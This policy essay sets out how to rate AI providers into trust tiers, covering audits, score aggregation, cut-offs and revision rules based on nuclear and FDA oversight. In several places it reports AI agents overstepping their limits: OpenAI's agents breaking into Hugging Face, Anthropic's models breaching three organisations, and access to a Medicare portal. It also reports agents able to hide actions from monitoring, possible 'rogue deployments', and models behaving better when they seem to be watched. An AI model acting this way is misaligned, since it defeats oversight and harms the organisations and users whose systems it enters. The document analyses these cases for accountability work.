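METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) was more ambitious, covering the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the four companies gave it access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information about how they used them. METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without people knowing. The assessment went beyond public products, as an AAL-2 audit should, but it covered only one month and one kind of risk.

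METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit concerned with AI systems escaping human control, then each sent one researcher to work inside OpenAI as a trial from 21 July to 11 August. The researchers could see internal code and documents and talk to some of the technical staff. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers found a way for agents to hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI says it has fixed the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the researchers have not verified this. Three weeks is short even for an AAL-1 audit, but the access was much deeper than that level requires.

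METR's 11 weeks at Anthropic come closest to AAL-2. Its researchers saw internal test scores and data on how the company trains its models, and interviewed the people building them. But they were investigating how much AI was speeding up research, so their work can't support a grade for privacy or protection against theft.

METR's *Featured Research* lists seven projects with companies between October 2025 and August 2026, not counting tests of individual models. All seven concern Anthropic or OpenAI, and only the four-company assessment also includes Google and Meta. METR has tested models from the Chinese providers DeepSeek and Alibaba, but without the companies' involvement, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. AVERI may add to the list, since Brundage's *The Launch of AVERI* mentions plans for pilot audits. For now, a ministry that required even an AAL-1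 audit would have very few providers to choose from.

### Costs, secrets and scarce auditors

Small companies would find audits expensive. Brundage and colleagues estimate that an AAL-1 audit would add 3% to 6% to the cost of a $10 million model like IBM's Granite, and an AAL-2 audit at least 10%. They say that their proposal covers only companies near the frontier, and that automation may reduce the price. They accept that careful companies could still lose out to rivals that skip audits, so they want nearly all frontier companies to take part. This doesn't help a small provider whose models are well behind the best, so a tier scheme would have to let it qualify more cheaply, perhaps with an audit of only the few claims that its tier depends on.

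AI companies also worry that auditors will take their secrets to competitors. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors work on the company's premises and devices, and that no single auditor sees all the sensitive material. OpenAI used similar precautions in its pilot, where the researchers' devices never left the building.

Such measures protect the company but do little for the public, which may never see what the auditors found. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while METR and Redwood agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact that summary, and the two auditors could not disclose on their own what it had removed. At Anthropic, METR was able to publish its 80% estimate, but the company redacted most of the reasoning behind it. METR admits that readers have to rely on its judgement more than they should.

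Brundage and colleagues would allow public summaries if the auditor confirms that they are fair, and would send disputes over redactions to arbitration. The *Frontier Risk Report* has a simpler safeguard that a rater could require everywhere. In it, METR states that, except where noted, the companies removed nothing important to the report's conclusions.

Auditors are scarce. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that METR has struggled to hire enough researchers even though it has the money. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* reports that Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, thinks an audit team needs an expert for every role in the development team. Brundage and colleagues propose combining specialist firms under one lead auditor and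 training academics, many of whom already have the technical skills, but this will take time. If a ministry demanded AAL-2 audits now, its top tier might consist of whichever companies had managed to book an auditor.

Audits can also turn into box-ticking, because companies that know what auditors measure may improve their results without reducing the risk. Brundage and colleagues would keep the goals of an audit fixed but let auditors choose their own tests and follow up anything suspicious. Chiodo doubts that documents are enough, because an auditor with a million of them can get no more done than one with none. He says auditors mainly need access to people. But an auditor who spends months with a company's staff may come to like them and find it harder to criticise their work.

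More access cannot make up for poor tests. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research says it is very difficult to ensure that results are informative outside the settings in which researchers tested the model. In August 2026, the non-profit Transluce reported that models change their behaviour depending on who the user appears to be. The differences were small on average, but models tended to be more cautious with employees of AI companies. If an auditor works at a company's offices on a company laptop, a model might respond as if the auditor were an employee and behave better than it would with a customer.

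## Turning scores into tiers

A very open provider that does little testing belongs in a high tier only if openness can make up for poor testing. A rater takes a position on this by choosing a rule for combining scores, even without saying so.

### Three rules for combining scores

The most familiar rule is a weighted average. If a provider has scores s₁ to sₙ in n domains, its overall score is

S = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ,

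where the weights w₁ to wₙ add up to 1. The AI Safety Index gives each of its six domains a weight of 1/6, so an extra point for Information Sharing cancels out a missing point for Risk Assessment, however bad the risk assessment is.

Another rule counts only the weakest score:

S = min(s₁, s₂, …, sₙ).

Under this rule, a high score on one criterion cannot make up for a low score on another. That is reasonable when a single failure, such as the theft of a model's weights, is enough to cause the harm.

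A compromise is an average subject to minimum requirements. A provider enters a tier if

S ≥ c, and sᵢ ≥ mᵢ in every domain i that has a minimum,

where S is the weighted average, c is the tier's cut-off and mᵢ is the minimum for domain i. Strengths can still make up for weaknesses, but not for a score below a minimum.

Averaging works best when several scores measure the same thing imperfectly. The Current Harms domain includes four safety benchmarks, and averaging them reduces the effect of an odd result on any one of them. But the domain also covers watermarking and privacy, and watermarking a chatbot's images doesn't help a user whose conversations have leaked.

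### The AI Safety Index under each rule

Anyone who tries to reproduce the index's overall scores from its printed grades will get lower figures. For Anthropic, the six letters convert to

(2.3 + 2.7 + 2.7 + 1.3 + 3.0 + 3.3) / 6 = 2.55,

but the published score is 2.66.

| Provider | Published score | Average of printed letters | Weakest domain grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | 2.55 | D+ |
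| OpenAI | 2.28 | 2.10 | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | 1.95 | D |
| Meta | 1.32 | 1.05 | F |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | 0.57 | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | 0.68 | F |
| xAI | 0.65 | 0.45 | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | 0.23 | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | 0.12 | F |

The likely reason is that the Future of Life Institute averages the exact domain scores and rounds them down only for printing. A domain score of 2.6 would appear as a C+, which converts back to 2.3. The gap can be larger for an F, which covers every score below 0.7. Mistral has five F's and a D-, and its published score is possible only if the scores behind the F's average a little over 0.2, so at least one reviewer must have given it a grade above F.

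These losses are large enough to change the order. Z.ai ranks just above Alibaba Cloud on the published overall scores but below it on the printed domain letters. A rater who reuses the index should therefore use the published overall scores and treat the domain letters as approximate.

One way to turn the scores into three tiers is to start the top tier at C- (1.7) and the middle tier at D- (0.7). The last column below shows the tiers if a provider also needs at least a C- for Risk Assessment to enter the top tier and at least a D- to enter the middle one.

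| Provider | By average | By weakest domain | By average, with a minimum for Risk Assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Top | Middle | Top |
| OpenAI | Top | Middle | Top |
| Google DeepMind | Top | Middle | Top |
| Meta | Middle | Bottom | Middle |
| Z.ai | Middle | Bottom | Bottom |
| Alibaba Cloud | Middle | Bottom | Bottom |
| xAI | Bottom | Bottom | Bottom |
| DeepSeek | Bottom | Bottom | Bottom |
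| Mistral | Bottom | Bottom | Bottom |

The weakest-domain rule leaves the top tier empty and puts Meta in the same tier as Mistral. No company scores lower in any of the other five domains than in Existential Safety, so the rule sorts companies by that grade alone. A school choosing a homework assistant would therefore be relying on a ranking of plans for controlling superhuman AI. Without that domain, the weakest grades would be C+ for Anthropic, C for OpenAI, C- for Google DeepMind, D- for Meta and F for the rest.

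Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud both have an F in Risk Assessment, so the minimum there drops them to the bottom tier. Their decent benchmark results no longer make up for the F. This seems right for buyers who worry about dangerous capabilities but needlessly strict for others.

Each additional minimum requirement gives the rater another chance to make a mistake. Suppose a provider meets every requirement, but the rater has a 5% chance of wrongly failing it on each one. If the mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one wrongful failure is 5% with a single requirement, 1 − 0.95⁶ ≈ 26% with one for each of the six domains, and 1 − 0.95³⁷ ≈ 85% with one for each of the index's 37 indicators. A rater should therefore set only a few minimum requirements, for failures that nothing else could make up for.

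A minimum grade for a whole domain may also not guarantee what the buyer needs. Even the three companies with a C+ for Risk Assessment ran no human uplift trials on the models examined, so a ministry that needs such a trial has to make it a separate requirement.

The grading scale also implicitly weights some improvements more than others. Moving from F to D- in one domain adds about 0.12 to a company's overall score, but moving from D- to D adds only 0.05. A company therefore gains more from doing something in an area it has neglected than from improving in one where it is already passable. That may be a sensible incentive, but it comes from the American system for grading students, not from an estimate of risk.

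### How much the weights matter

No set of domain weights can reverse the order at the top of the AI Safety Index. In all six domains, Anthropic's published letter grade equals or beats OpenAI's, OpenAI's equals or beats Google DeepMind's, and Google DeepMind's beats every remaining company's.

The one exception is Risk Assessment, where the Future of Life Institute reports that OpenAI now leads. The letter grades don't show this lead because both companies have a C+ there, which means they are less than 0.4 points apart. If the other five domains had equal weights, Risk Assessment would need well over half of the total weight to put OpenAI first.

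The order is less secure further down. Meta ranks ahead of Z.ai, but Z.ai scores a full point better on Current Harms. Based on the printed letter grades, Z.ai would overtake Meta if that domain's weight rose from 17% to more than about 44% and the other domains shared the rest equally. A buyer who mainly wants a well-behaved product might well choose such weights.

Tests of individual models are much more sensitive to the choice of weights. Deniz and colleagues re-ranked the 15 models with the best overall scores, using six sets of weights. One set weighted all nine groups of tests equally, and the others reflected the priorities of particular users. The healthcare weights, for instance, emphasised invented facts, privacy and safety.

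| Weights | Model in first place | Provider |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | GPT-5 | OpenAI |
| Healthcare | Claude-4.5 | Anthropic |
| Coding assistant | GPT-5 | OpenAI |
| Customer chatbot | Gemini 3 | Google |
| Content moderation | GPT-5 | OpenAI |
| Research | GPT-4o | OpenAI |

Four different models ranked first, depending on the weights. On average, switching from one set of weights to another reversed the order of 27% of the pairs of models. GPT-4o moved the most, from first for research to 14th as a coding assistant. It scored 91.1 for privacy but 51.4 for resistance to jailbreaks, while GPT-5 scored 69.4 and 90.2. A buyer who cared only about these two scores would prefer GPT-4o if privacy had more than about 64% of the weight, and GPT-5 otherwise.

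These results compare models and are not a ranking of companies. If each provider is judged by its best model, OpenAI comes first under four of the six sets of weights, so the top provider changes less with the weights than the top model does. The names in the table are also misleading. According to the paper's appendix, "GPT-5" is the smaller GPT-5 mini, "Claude-4.5" is Claude Haiku 4.5 and "Gemini 3" is a preview of Gemini 3 Flash, so the results are weak evidence about the companies' flagship models.

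To address the objection that the six sets of weights were chosen to produce disagreement, Deniz and colleagues also tried 10,000 random sets. The four leading models under equal weights together took first place in 82% of them, though eight different models came first at least once. They conclude that broad tiers are stable and that only the order within a tier is sensitive to the weights. Their figures only partly support this, because on average a third of the top five under equal weights fell out of the top five under random ones. A top tier of five models would therefore often have different members.

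### How far two indices agree

Eight companies appear in both the AI Safety Index and the Foundation Model Transparency Index. The table ranks these eight against each other on each index so that readers can compare the two orders.

| Provider | Safety rank | Transparency rank | Difference squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Google | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Meta | 4 | 5 | 1 |
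| Alibaba | 5 | 6 | 1 |
| xAI | 6 | 8 | 4 |
| DeepSeek | 7 | 4 | 9 |
| Mistral | 8 | 7 | 1 |

Spearman's rank correlation is 1 if two orders are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated. The squared differences add up to 18, so for these eight companies it is

1 − (6 × 18) / (8 × (8² − 1)) ≈ 0.79.

Ratings of companies' environmental, social and governance (ESG) performance are a useful benchmark, since investors have relied on them for years. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared six ESG rating agencies and found correlations between pairs of agencies from 0.38 to 0.71, with an average of 0.54. The two AI indices seem to agree more closely, though the ESG figures are correlations of scores, not ranks.

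But eight companies are too few for much confidence. DeepSeek alone accounts for half of the total of 18, and without it the correlation would be 0.93. The comparison also leaves out IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, which have the three highest transparency scores. The AI Safety Index doesn't grade them, so it's unknown whether they would do as well on safety.

The agreement is also not fully independent, because the two indexes cover some of the same practices. Wan and colleagues' list of indicators for the transparency index includes bug bounties, whistleblower protection, outside testing before release and publication of the system prompt (the standing instructions that a provider gives its model). The AI Safety Index has indicators for all of these. A company that publishes a whistleblowing policy can therefore raise its score on both.

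Both indices put Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in the top three of the eight companies, which is some support for placing them in one tier. But a tier boundary below third place would be much less secure in the transparency index, where OpenAI is only three points ahead of DeepSeek. The average company gained more than that by corresponding with the scorers.

Rankings in the same index can also change sharply between editions. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that, of the six companies scored in every edition, Meta and OpenAI were the top two in 2023 and the bottom two in 2025. The rank correlation between those editions is about −0.66, so the order was closer to reversed than unchanged. New indicators may explain part of this, but a buyer still using the 2023 order would be badly misinformed.

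Berg and colleagues attributed 56% of the ESG agencies' disagreement to different ways of measuring the same thing, 38% to covering different things, and only 6% to weights. If AI ratings are similar, raters who want to agree should focus more on how they measure safety than on the weights. Weights could still decide the order of closely matched providers, as they did for the models.

### Where a cut-off should lie

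One way to choose cut-offs is to place them in large gaps between scores, because a small scoring error is unlikely to move a provider across one. The largest gaps in the AI Safety Index are 0.69 points between Google DeepMind and Meta and 0.44 points between Meta and Z.ai. But a gap only separates better providers from worse ones, and even the better ones may not be good enough. The Future of Life Institute says the index's strongest performers are still far from adequate. A scheme that always put the best third of providers in its top tier would still label them trustworthy.

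A better starting point is the cost of being wrong. Let B be what a customer gains in a year by relying on a provider, p the probability that the provider fails the customer in that year, and L the loss if it does. Relying on the provider is worthwhile on average if

p × L < B, or equivalently p < B / L.

B is the gain over the next best option. If another product is nearly as useful, B is small, and the customer should accept very little risk.

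Suppose a ministry is considering a provider for two uses, drafting public leaflets and summarising confidential files. The figures are invented.

| | Public leaflets | Confidential files |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly gain (B) | $200,000 | $1 million |
| Loss from a failure (L) | $400,000 | $200 million |
| Highest acceptable probability of failure (B / L) | 50% | 0.5% |

To turn these probabilities into cut-offs, the ministry needs to know how often providers with a given score fail. Suppose a provider that scores 20 out of 100 has a 50% chance of failing in a year, and every ten extra points halve that chance. The cut-off is then

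20 + 10 × log₂(0.5 × L / B),

which gives 20 for the leaflets and about 86 for the files.

### Why one tier list cannot serve both uses

If the ministry kept a single list of approved providers, it might compromise on a cut-off of 60. A provider with 60 points has a 3.1% chance of failing, so giving it the confidential files would carry an expected loss of about $6.25 million a year, for a gain of $1 million. The ministry would also turn away a provider with 50 points that could have written the leaflets. The expected loss from using that provider is only $25,000 a year, so refusing it wastes about $175,000.

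Moving the cut-off reduces one of these mistakes but increases the other. The ministry therefore needs a separate list for each kind of use, with its own cut-off and probably its own minimum requirements. Uses with a similar ratio of gain to loss can share a list, and the ministry can use the same evidence for every list, so the extra work is modest.

The weak point of this method is that no index discussed here includes an estimate of how often providers at each score fail their customers. For the leaflets, a rough guess is good enough, because almost any established provider should have less than a 50% chance of failing. For the files, it would take about 600 provider-years without a failure to be 95% confident that the yearly probability of failure is below 0.5%, since 0.995⁶⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. Nine companies would need more than 60 years to build up that record, and their models would change many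 times in that period.

For high-stakes uses, it may therefore be easier to reduce the loss than to find a provider with a high enough score. If the ministry removed names and gave the provider only a few files at a time, a leak might cost $10 million instead of $200 million. The acceptable probability of failure would then rise from 0.5% to 10%, as long as these precautions didn't make the product less useful.

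The calculation also assumes that the customer bears the loss. This is roughly true of a leaked file or a service that stops working. But if a provider's model helps somebody build a biological weapon, the victims are unlikely to be the provider's customers. A company comparing only its own gains and losses could rationally buy from a careless provider, because the purchase adds almost nothing to its own risk. Cut-offs for dangerous capabilities therefore have to account for the public's losses, because cut-offs based only on a customer's own figures will nearly always be too low.

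## Rules for promotion and demotion

A tier can be out of date within weeks. The Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence for its latest AI Safety Index on 3 June 2026, so OpenAI's grade of C doesn't reflect the break-in that July, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A buyer who waits for the next edition will rely on the old grade for months.

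A revision rule sets out in advance what will move a provider between tiers, how quickly, and how a demoted provider can return. The institute can manage without one because its grades have no fixed consequences. A ministry that gives top-tier providers its confidential files needs one, partly to stop officials from protecting a favourite supplier or dropping one that has annoyed them. Two American regulators have dealt with this kind of problem.

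### How the United States grades nuclear reactors

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) places each operating reactor in one of five columns of a table called the action matrix. The NRC's *Operating Reactor Assessment Program* (2026) sets out the rules. A reactor's column depends on inspectors' findings and on performance figures that its operator reports every quarter. Each result has a colour that shows its safety significance: green for very low, white for low, yellow for moderate and red for high.

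| Column | What puts a reactor there | What the NRC does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Only green results, or white findings that the operator identified itself | Carries out normal inspections |
| 2 | Any other white results | Adds an inspection of the causes and repairs |
| 3 | One yellow result | Adds a broader inspection; a senior regional official meets the operator |
| 4 | Two or more yellow results, or one red | Adds a still broader inspection that covers safety culture; sets written conditions for leaving the column |
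| 5 | Unacceptable performance overall | Orders the reactor to shut down |

For 2025, 90 of the 95 operating reactors were in the top category, according to RTO Insider's *NRC Finds Minor Violations, Elevates Oversight of 5 Reactors* (2026).

The matrix doesn't average results, so one red result puts a reactor in column 4 even if everything else is green. The NRC can demote a reactor without waiting for the quarter to end, and it backdates the move to the start of the quarter in which inspectors raised the problem. The operator may appeal, but the finding counts until the NRC changes it in writing.

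Moving back up takes longer because the reactor has to pass an extra inspection. If a bad performance figure recovers on its own, the NRC opens a substitute finding of the same colour, which keeps the reactor in its column until inspectors are satisfied that the operator has dealt with the cause. In 2023, the NRC dropped a rule that a finding had to count for at least four quarters, so a reactor's return now depends on evidence of repair rather than elapsed time.

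The rules for leaving column 4 are stricter. The operator agrees to a list of actions, and the reactor stays in column 4 until inspectors have confirmed them, even if no findings remain open. According to the NRC, real improvement at this stage typically takes longer than several quarters. The agency may continue some of the extra oversight for two years after the reactor leaves column 4.

NRC officials can order more or less oversight than a plant's column prescribes, but they can't use this power to move the plant to another column. The agency's top executive has to approve each exception, and the NRC publishes the reasons. A ministry that needed to keep buying from a demoted provider could use the same arrangement. The provider would stay in the lower tier, and the exception would be public.

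Unlike AI raters, the NRC has its own inspectors based at the plants and can order a reactor to close. AI providers also have a stronger reason than reactor operators to hide bad news, because a demoted provider may lose customers, while a demoted reactor mostly faces more inspections.

### The FDA's attempt to certify software companies

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) launched a pilot in July 2017 that came closer to a trust tier for technology companies. It covered software that counts as a medical device, such as a program that helps diagnose a disease. The FDA would appraise a company's development practices and culture, then review individual products more lightly if the company did well. RAPS's *FDA acknowledges shortcomings of Pre-Cert pilot in report* describes this as approving products according to how much regulators trust the manufacturer.

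FDA's *The Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* (2022) reports that the pilot ended in September 2022 mainly because the agency lacked legal authority. The FDA could formally apply the new approach only to products in one approval route, so few qualified. The pilot had only nine participants because a US agency needs special permission to ask ten or more parties for the same information. The FDA could not make them provide more than the law already required, and it struggled to compare what they volunteered. Every product still went through the normal review throughout the pilot.

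Some of the problems would have remained even if the FDA had been given new powers. It began its appraisals without fixed criteria, to avoid narrowing the design too early, and the results were too vague to support decisions. It also found that appraising a company could not replace reviews of clinical performance and cybersecurity for all moderate-risk products. A good company can still make a product with a security hole, so a trusted AI provider's new model would still need its own tests.

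In the appraisals, the FDA learned more from figures showing whether a company's processes worked, such as defects and complaints, than from written procedures alone. Reviewers could work with either a one-line statement that a company had passed or the full appraisal report, but a summary in between raised more questions than it answered. An AI rater might therefore publish the tier for most readers and the complete reasoning for those who want to check it.

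### A procedure for AI providers

The following procedure adapts these rules for AI providers. The time limits are suggestions.

1. Review every provider every six months. If the indicators or reviewers have changed, also calculate the score on the old basis.
2. Start an extra review within two weeks if a provider releases a new flagship model, has a serious incident, weakens a safety policy or turns out to have made a false statement.
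3. Remove expired evidence. A test result expires when the provider replaces the model, credit for a promise expires when the provider withdraws it, and an unchecked claim expires after a year.
4. Promote a provider if it reaches the entry score at two scheduled reviews in a row and meets every minimum requirement.
5. Demote a provider at a scheduled review if its score has fallen below the entry score by more than the buffer.
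6. Demote a provider immediately, whatever its score, if it stops meeting a minimum requirement or has lied about something its tier depends on. After a serious incident, suspend the affected uses while investigating.
7. Publish the reasons for a demotion and the conditions for return. Let the provider appeal within 30 days to people who took no part in the decision, but keep the demotion in force in the meantime.
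8. Restore the tier when someone independent of the provider has confirmed that it meets the conditions. Check the provider more often for the next two years.

Providers release new models too often for a full review each time to be practical. In most cases, the rater can leave the provider's tier unchanged and keep the new model out of sensitive uses until it passes the necessary tests.

Demotion should be faster than promotion where a mistake could be very costly. The ministry in the earlier example gains $1 million a year by letting a provider summarise confidential files and would lose $200 million if the files leaked. After an incident, officials suspect the provider now has a 10% chance of leaking them within a year, or about 5% within six months. If they are right, using it for another six months has an expected loss of $10 million. Suspending it for that time costs $500,000, so suspension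 makes sense if the suspicion has more than about a 5% chance of being correct.

The ministry should, however, keep using the provider for public leaflets while it investigates. Six months of help with them is worth $100,000, and the expected loss is only 5% of $400,000, or $20,000.

A sudden demotion can cause harm if a hospital or tax office has built its systems on the provider. The ministry can reduce this harm by stopping new uses straight away but giving existing users a deadline to move, unless their data is in immediate danger.

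### Why the buffer matters

The Future of Life Institute scored OpenAI 2.31 in its Winter 2025 AI Safety Index, just above the 2.3 needed for a C+. In July 2026, OpenAI's score fell to 2.28, a C. If a ministry had required a C+ for its top tier, that drop of 0.03 points would have demoted OpenAI.

A few small changes of opinion could produce a difference of that size. Suppose five reviewers grade each of the six domains. If one of them lowers a single grade from B to B-, the overall score falls by

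0.3 / (5 × 6) = 0.01.

Three such changes would be enough to explain OpenAI's fall.

With a buffer of 0.2, a provider would enter the tier at 2.3 and leave only if it fell below 2.1, so OpenAI would have stayed. Suppose a provider's safety practices never change and deserve a score of exactly 2.3, but its actual scores vary randomly around that with a standard deviation of 0.1. Without a buffer, it would fall below 2.3 in about half of all editions. With the buffer, it would have about a 2% chance of losing its tier in any one edition.

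A buffer between the promotion and demotion scores can leave two providers with the same score in different tiers. If OpenAI and Google DeepMind both scored 2.2 in the next edition, OpenAI would keep its place and Google DeepMind, which now scores 2.01, would stay outside the tier. This is somewhat unfair to Google DeepMind, but it saves customers from switching providers because of noise in the scores. A wide buffer would also protect a provider whose standards really are slipping, so the rater should estimate the noise first, perhaps by having two panels grade the same evidence. Minimum requirements should have no buffer, since a provider either ran a required test or didn't.

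### Meta's rise and xAI's fall

Meta rose from sixth to fourth place between the two editions, while xAI fell from fourth to seventh.

| | Meta, winter 2025 | Meta, summer 2026 | xAI, winter 2025 | xAI, summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Overall score** | 1.10 | 1.32 | 1.17 | 0.65 |
| **Risk Assessment** | D | D+ | D | D- |
| **Current Harms** | D+ | D- | F | F |
| **Safety Frameworks** | D+ | C- | D+ | D |
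| **Existential Safety** | F | F | F | F |
| **Governance** | D | D+ | D | F |
| **Information Sharing** | D- | D+ | C | D |
| **Answered the survey** | No | Yes | Yes | No |

A revision rule should use scores and ignore ranks, because ranks are misleading. In winter, only 0.07 points separated fourth place from sixth. Meta would have reached fourth even if its score had stayed at 1.10, because xAI and Z.ai both dropped below that.

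Some of the change in Meta's score seems to reflect its conduct. The Future of Life Institute reports that Meta ran more internal tests, had more outside testing, and published a fuller safety framework. Reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI and found large gaps in its tests for dangerous capabilities.

The survey probably explains another part of these changes. Answering it is one of the ten indicators for Information Sharing, and companies can use their answers to describe unpublished whistleblowing policies, which helps their Governance grade. Between these two editions, Meta started answering and xAI stopped. By the printed letter grades, those two domains account for about three-quarters of xAI's fall and more than half of Meta's gains, but the grades don't show how much of this came from the survey itself. Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, told Axios that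 companies' growing participation "shows that they care", which may be true, but participating doesn't make their models safer.

The two editions also used slightly different indicators and reviewers. The institute kept all 35 of the earlier indicators and added two, for major safety incidents and military use, both in Current Harms, the only domain in which Meta's grade fell. Reviewers mentioned a $375 million jury finding against Meta over children's safety, so part of the drop may come from measuring harm that the earlier edition didn't cover properly. Six of the earlier edition's eight reviewers returned, and one new reviewer joined.

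Other companies' scores provide a rough check on whether the marking became stricter. Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud each either answered the survey both times or neither time, yet their scores fell by an average of 0.30. All three dropped to an F in Risk Assessment. Anthropic and OpenAI fell from B to C+ in that domain, even though OpenAI took the lead in it. Reviewers may have expected more because models had become more dangerous, or the newer models may have come with less evidence.

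If the 0.30 drop reflects a general tightening, xAI's fall of 0.52 was only 0.22 worse than expected, and Meta's rise of 0.22 was 0.52 better than expected. Meta's improvement therefore looks more solid than xAI's decline, though three companies are a weak basis for comparison.

Under the procedure, the rater would ask the six continuing reviewers to grade each domain without the new indicators and publish that result beside the main one. With a middle tier that starts at 0.7 and a buffer of 0.2, DeepSeek's score of 0.47 would trigger automatic demotion, but xAI's 0.65 would not. xAI would still face an extra review because reviewers criticised it over reports that people had used Grok to create child sexual abuse material on a large scale, and no buffer should delay action on an incident like that.

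### The withdrawn pledges to pause

Anthropic used to promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Its new policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that promise. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

Other companies have made changes similar to Anthropic's. According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI's updated framework lets it adjust its requirements depending on what competitors do, Google DeepMind has effectively voided its earlier pause commitments, and Meta has weakened its own. One reviewer warned that such conditions could lead each company to relax because another has, lowering standards at all of them.

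The companies have a serious argument for the change, which is that a careful company that stops alone may let a less careful one take the lead. Anthropic and OpenAI have since endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive has said he would support a pause. But all of them want several companies in several countries, including the United States and China, to stop at the same time on terms that others can verify. Their proposals also don't specify what would start or end a pause, or who would decide.

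Anthropic's change barely affected its overall score on the index, which went from 2.67 to 2.66. Its Safety Frameworks grade rose from C+ to B- because reviewers credited its detailed thresholds and the outside reviews of its risk reports. They strongly criticised the withdrawal, but the improvements elsewhere outweighed it.

When a provider weakens a policy, the procedure requires an extra review, and the rater removes any points that depended on the old promise. If a top tier starting at C- also required an unconditional pledge to pause, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind would immediately lose their places, leaving the tier empty. The rater has to decide in advance whether the pledge is important enough to justify that result.

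A provider's pledge to stop work under certain conditions may lapse when a competitor catches up. For a ministry choosing an office assistant, that probably isn't grounds for demotion. For a government deciding which company to trust with unusually dangerous research, such a pledge is worth little, because it lapses when the government would most need it. That government would do better to write the conditions for stopping into a contract, which the provider can't change by publishing a new policy.

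Anthropic at least changed its policy openly. A rater should penalize that less than leaving a promise on a website while secretly breaking it. A company that openly drops a promise loses credit for that promise, but one that secretly breaks it has made a false statement, so the rater can no longer rely on its other unchecked claims either.

### Three security incidents

The attack on Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July 2026, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI concluded on 20 July, nine days after the attack began and four days after the disclosure, that its own agents were probably responsible. OpenAI published the report on 26 August, 37 days after reaching that conclusion, and METR and Redwood Research published their own findings the same day.

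The procedure requires an immediate suspension of uses that could expose a customer to the same failure, and an extra review by early August. A ministry might stop OpenAI's agents from working on its networks but let staff keep drafting leaflets with a chatbot. To end the suspension, OpenAI would need independent confirmation that it could detect and stop such behaviour. Its own account would not be enough, nor would an outside report that explained the attack without testing the repairs.

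The rater also has to avoid counting the incident more than once. A single failure could lower OpenAI's marks for risk assessment, current harms and incident reporting. The NRC has a rule against counting both an inspection finding and a poor performance figure if they have the same cause. An AI rater could likewise count the break-in once, under current harms, and deduct further points only for a separate fault, such as slow disclosure.

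On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests. The earliest test was in April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026), at least three months before the disclosure.

That delay could mean that Anthropic monitored poorly but quickly admitted the breaches after finding them in late July, or that it had known since April without telling three organisations or any of its customers. A rater should therefore ask when the provider discovered the incident and when it told those affected, and an auditor should check the discovery date against internal records. Meanwhile, the ministry should suspend the affected uses just as it would for OpenAI, since a breach is no less harmful when the company responsible reports it.

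OpenAI was also late in reporting access to an online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The procedure treats the access and the late notice separately. The access counts as an incident, whose seriousness depends on what was exposed and what anyone did with it. The delay counts against OpenAI's incident reporting even if no patient was harmed, because people can't protect themselves from a breach they haven't heard about. If OpenAI had promised to report such access within a certain time, missing the deadline would also mean the promise should no longer earn it points.

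### Punishing harm without punishing candour

If a provider loses its tier for reporting a failure while a silent competitor keeps its own, other companies will learn to say nothing.

The NRC changed its rules in 2026 to deal with a similar problem. It wanted to encourage operators to find and fix problems before an emergency, so it decided that white findings identified by the operator would no longer count in the action matrix (Safford, 2026, *Staff Requirements*). These findings no longer move an operator to a lower column, but inspectors still follow up on them.

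The exemption covers only findings of low significance. A separate rule can exclude more serious findings about old design faults if the operator found them through a voluntary effort, routine checks were unlikely to reveal them, and the operator corrects them within a reasonable time. The NRC still publishes such a finding with its actual colour and inspects the repair. The rule doesn't cover faults that became apparent on their own.

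By that standard, OpenAI would get little credit for discovering its role in the Hugging Face attack, because the victim had already disclosed it. Anthropic might get some for its disclosure, depending on how it found the breaches. But breaking into three organisations is too serious for an exemption meant for minor faults.

After a serious incident, a rater can suspend the provider to protect customers and separately penalize it, for example by lowering its score for the next two years. The suspension lasts until the provider has fixed the problem, no matter who reported it. The penalty can be much smaller if the provider reported the incident promptly.

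How much smaller depends on the chance of getting caught. Suppose an honest report would cost a provider $50 million in lost business, and outsiders have a 20% chance of discovering the incident if the provider hides it. A provider that cares only about money will report it only if getting caught would cost more than

$50 million / 0.20 = $250 million.

If the rater halves the cost of an honest report, the penalty needed to deter concealment falls from $250 million to $125 million. If audits and whistleblowers then raise the chance of discovery to 50%, it falls to $50 million. A rater can't fine anyone, so it may have trouble imposing a $250 million penalty, but losing the top tier for several years could plausibly cost a large provider $50 million.

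A rule can therefore make honesty less damaging to a provider than dishonesty, but the rater can't stop customers from leaving after a frank report, and they may have good reason to leave.

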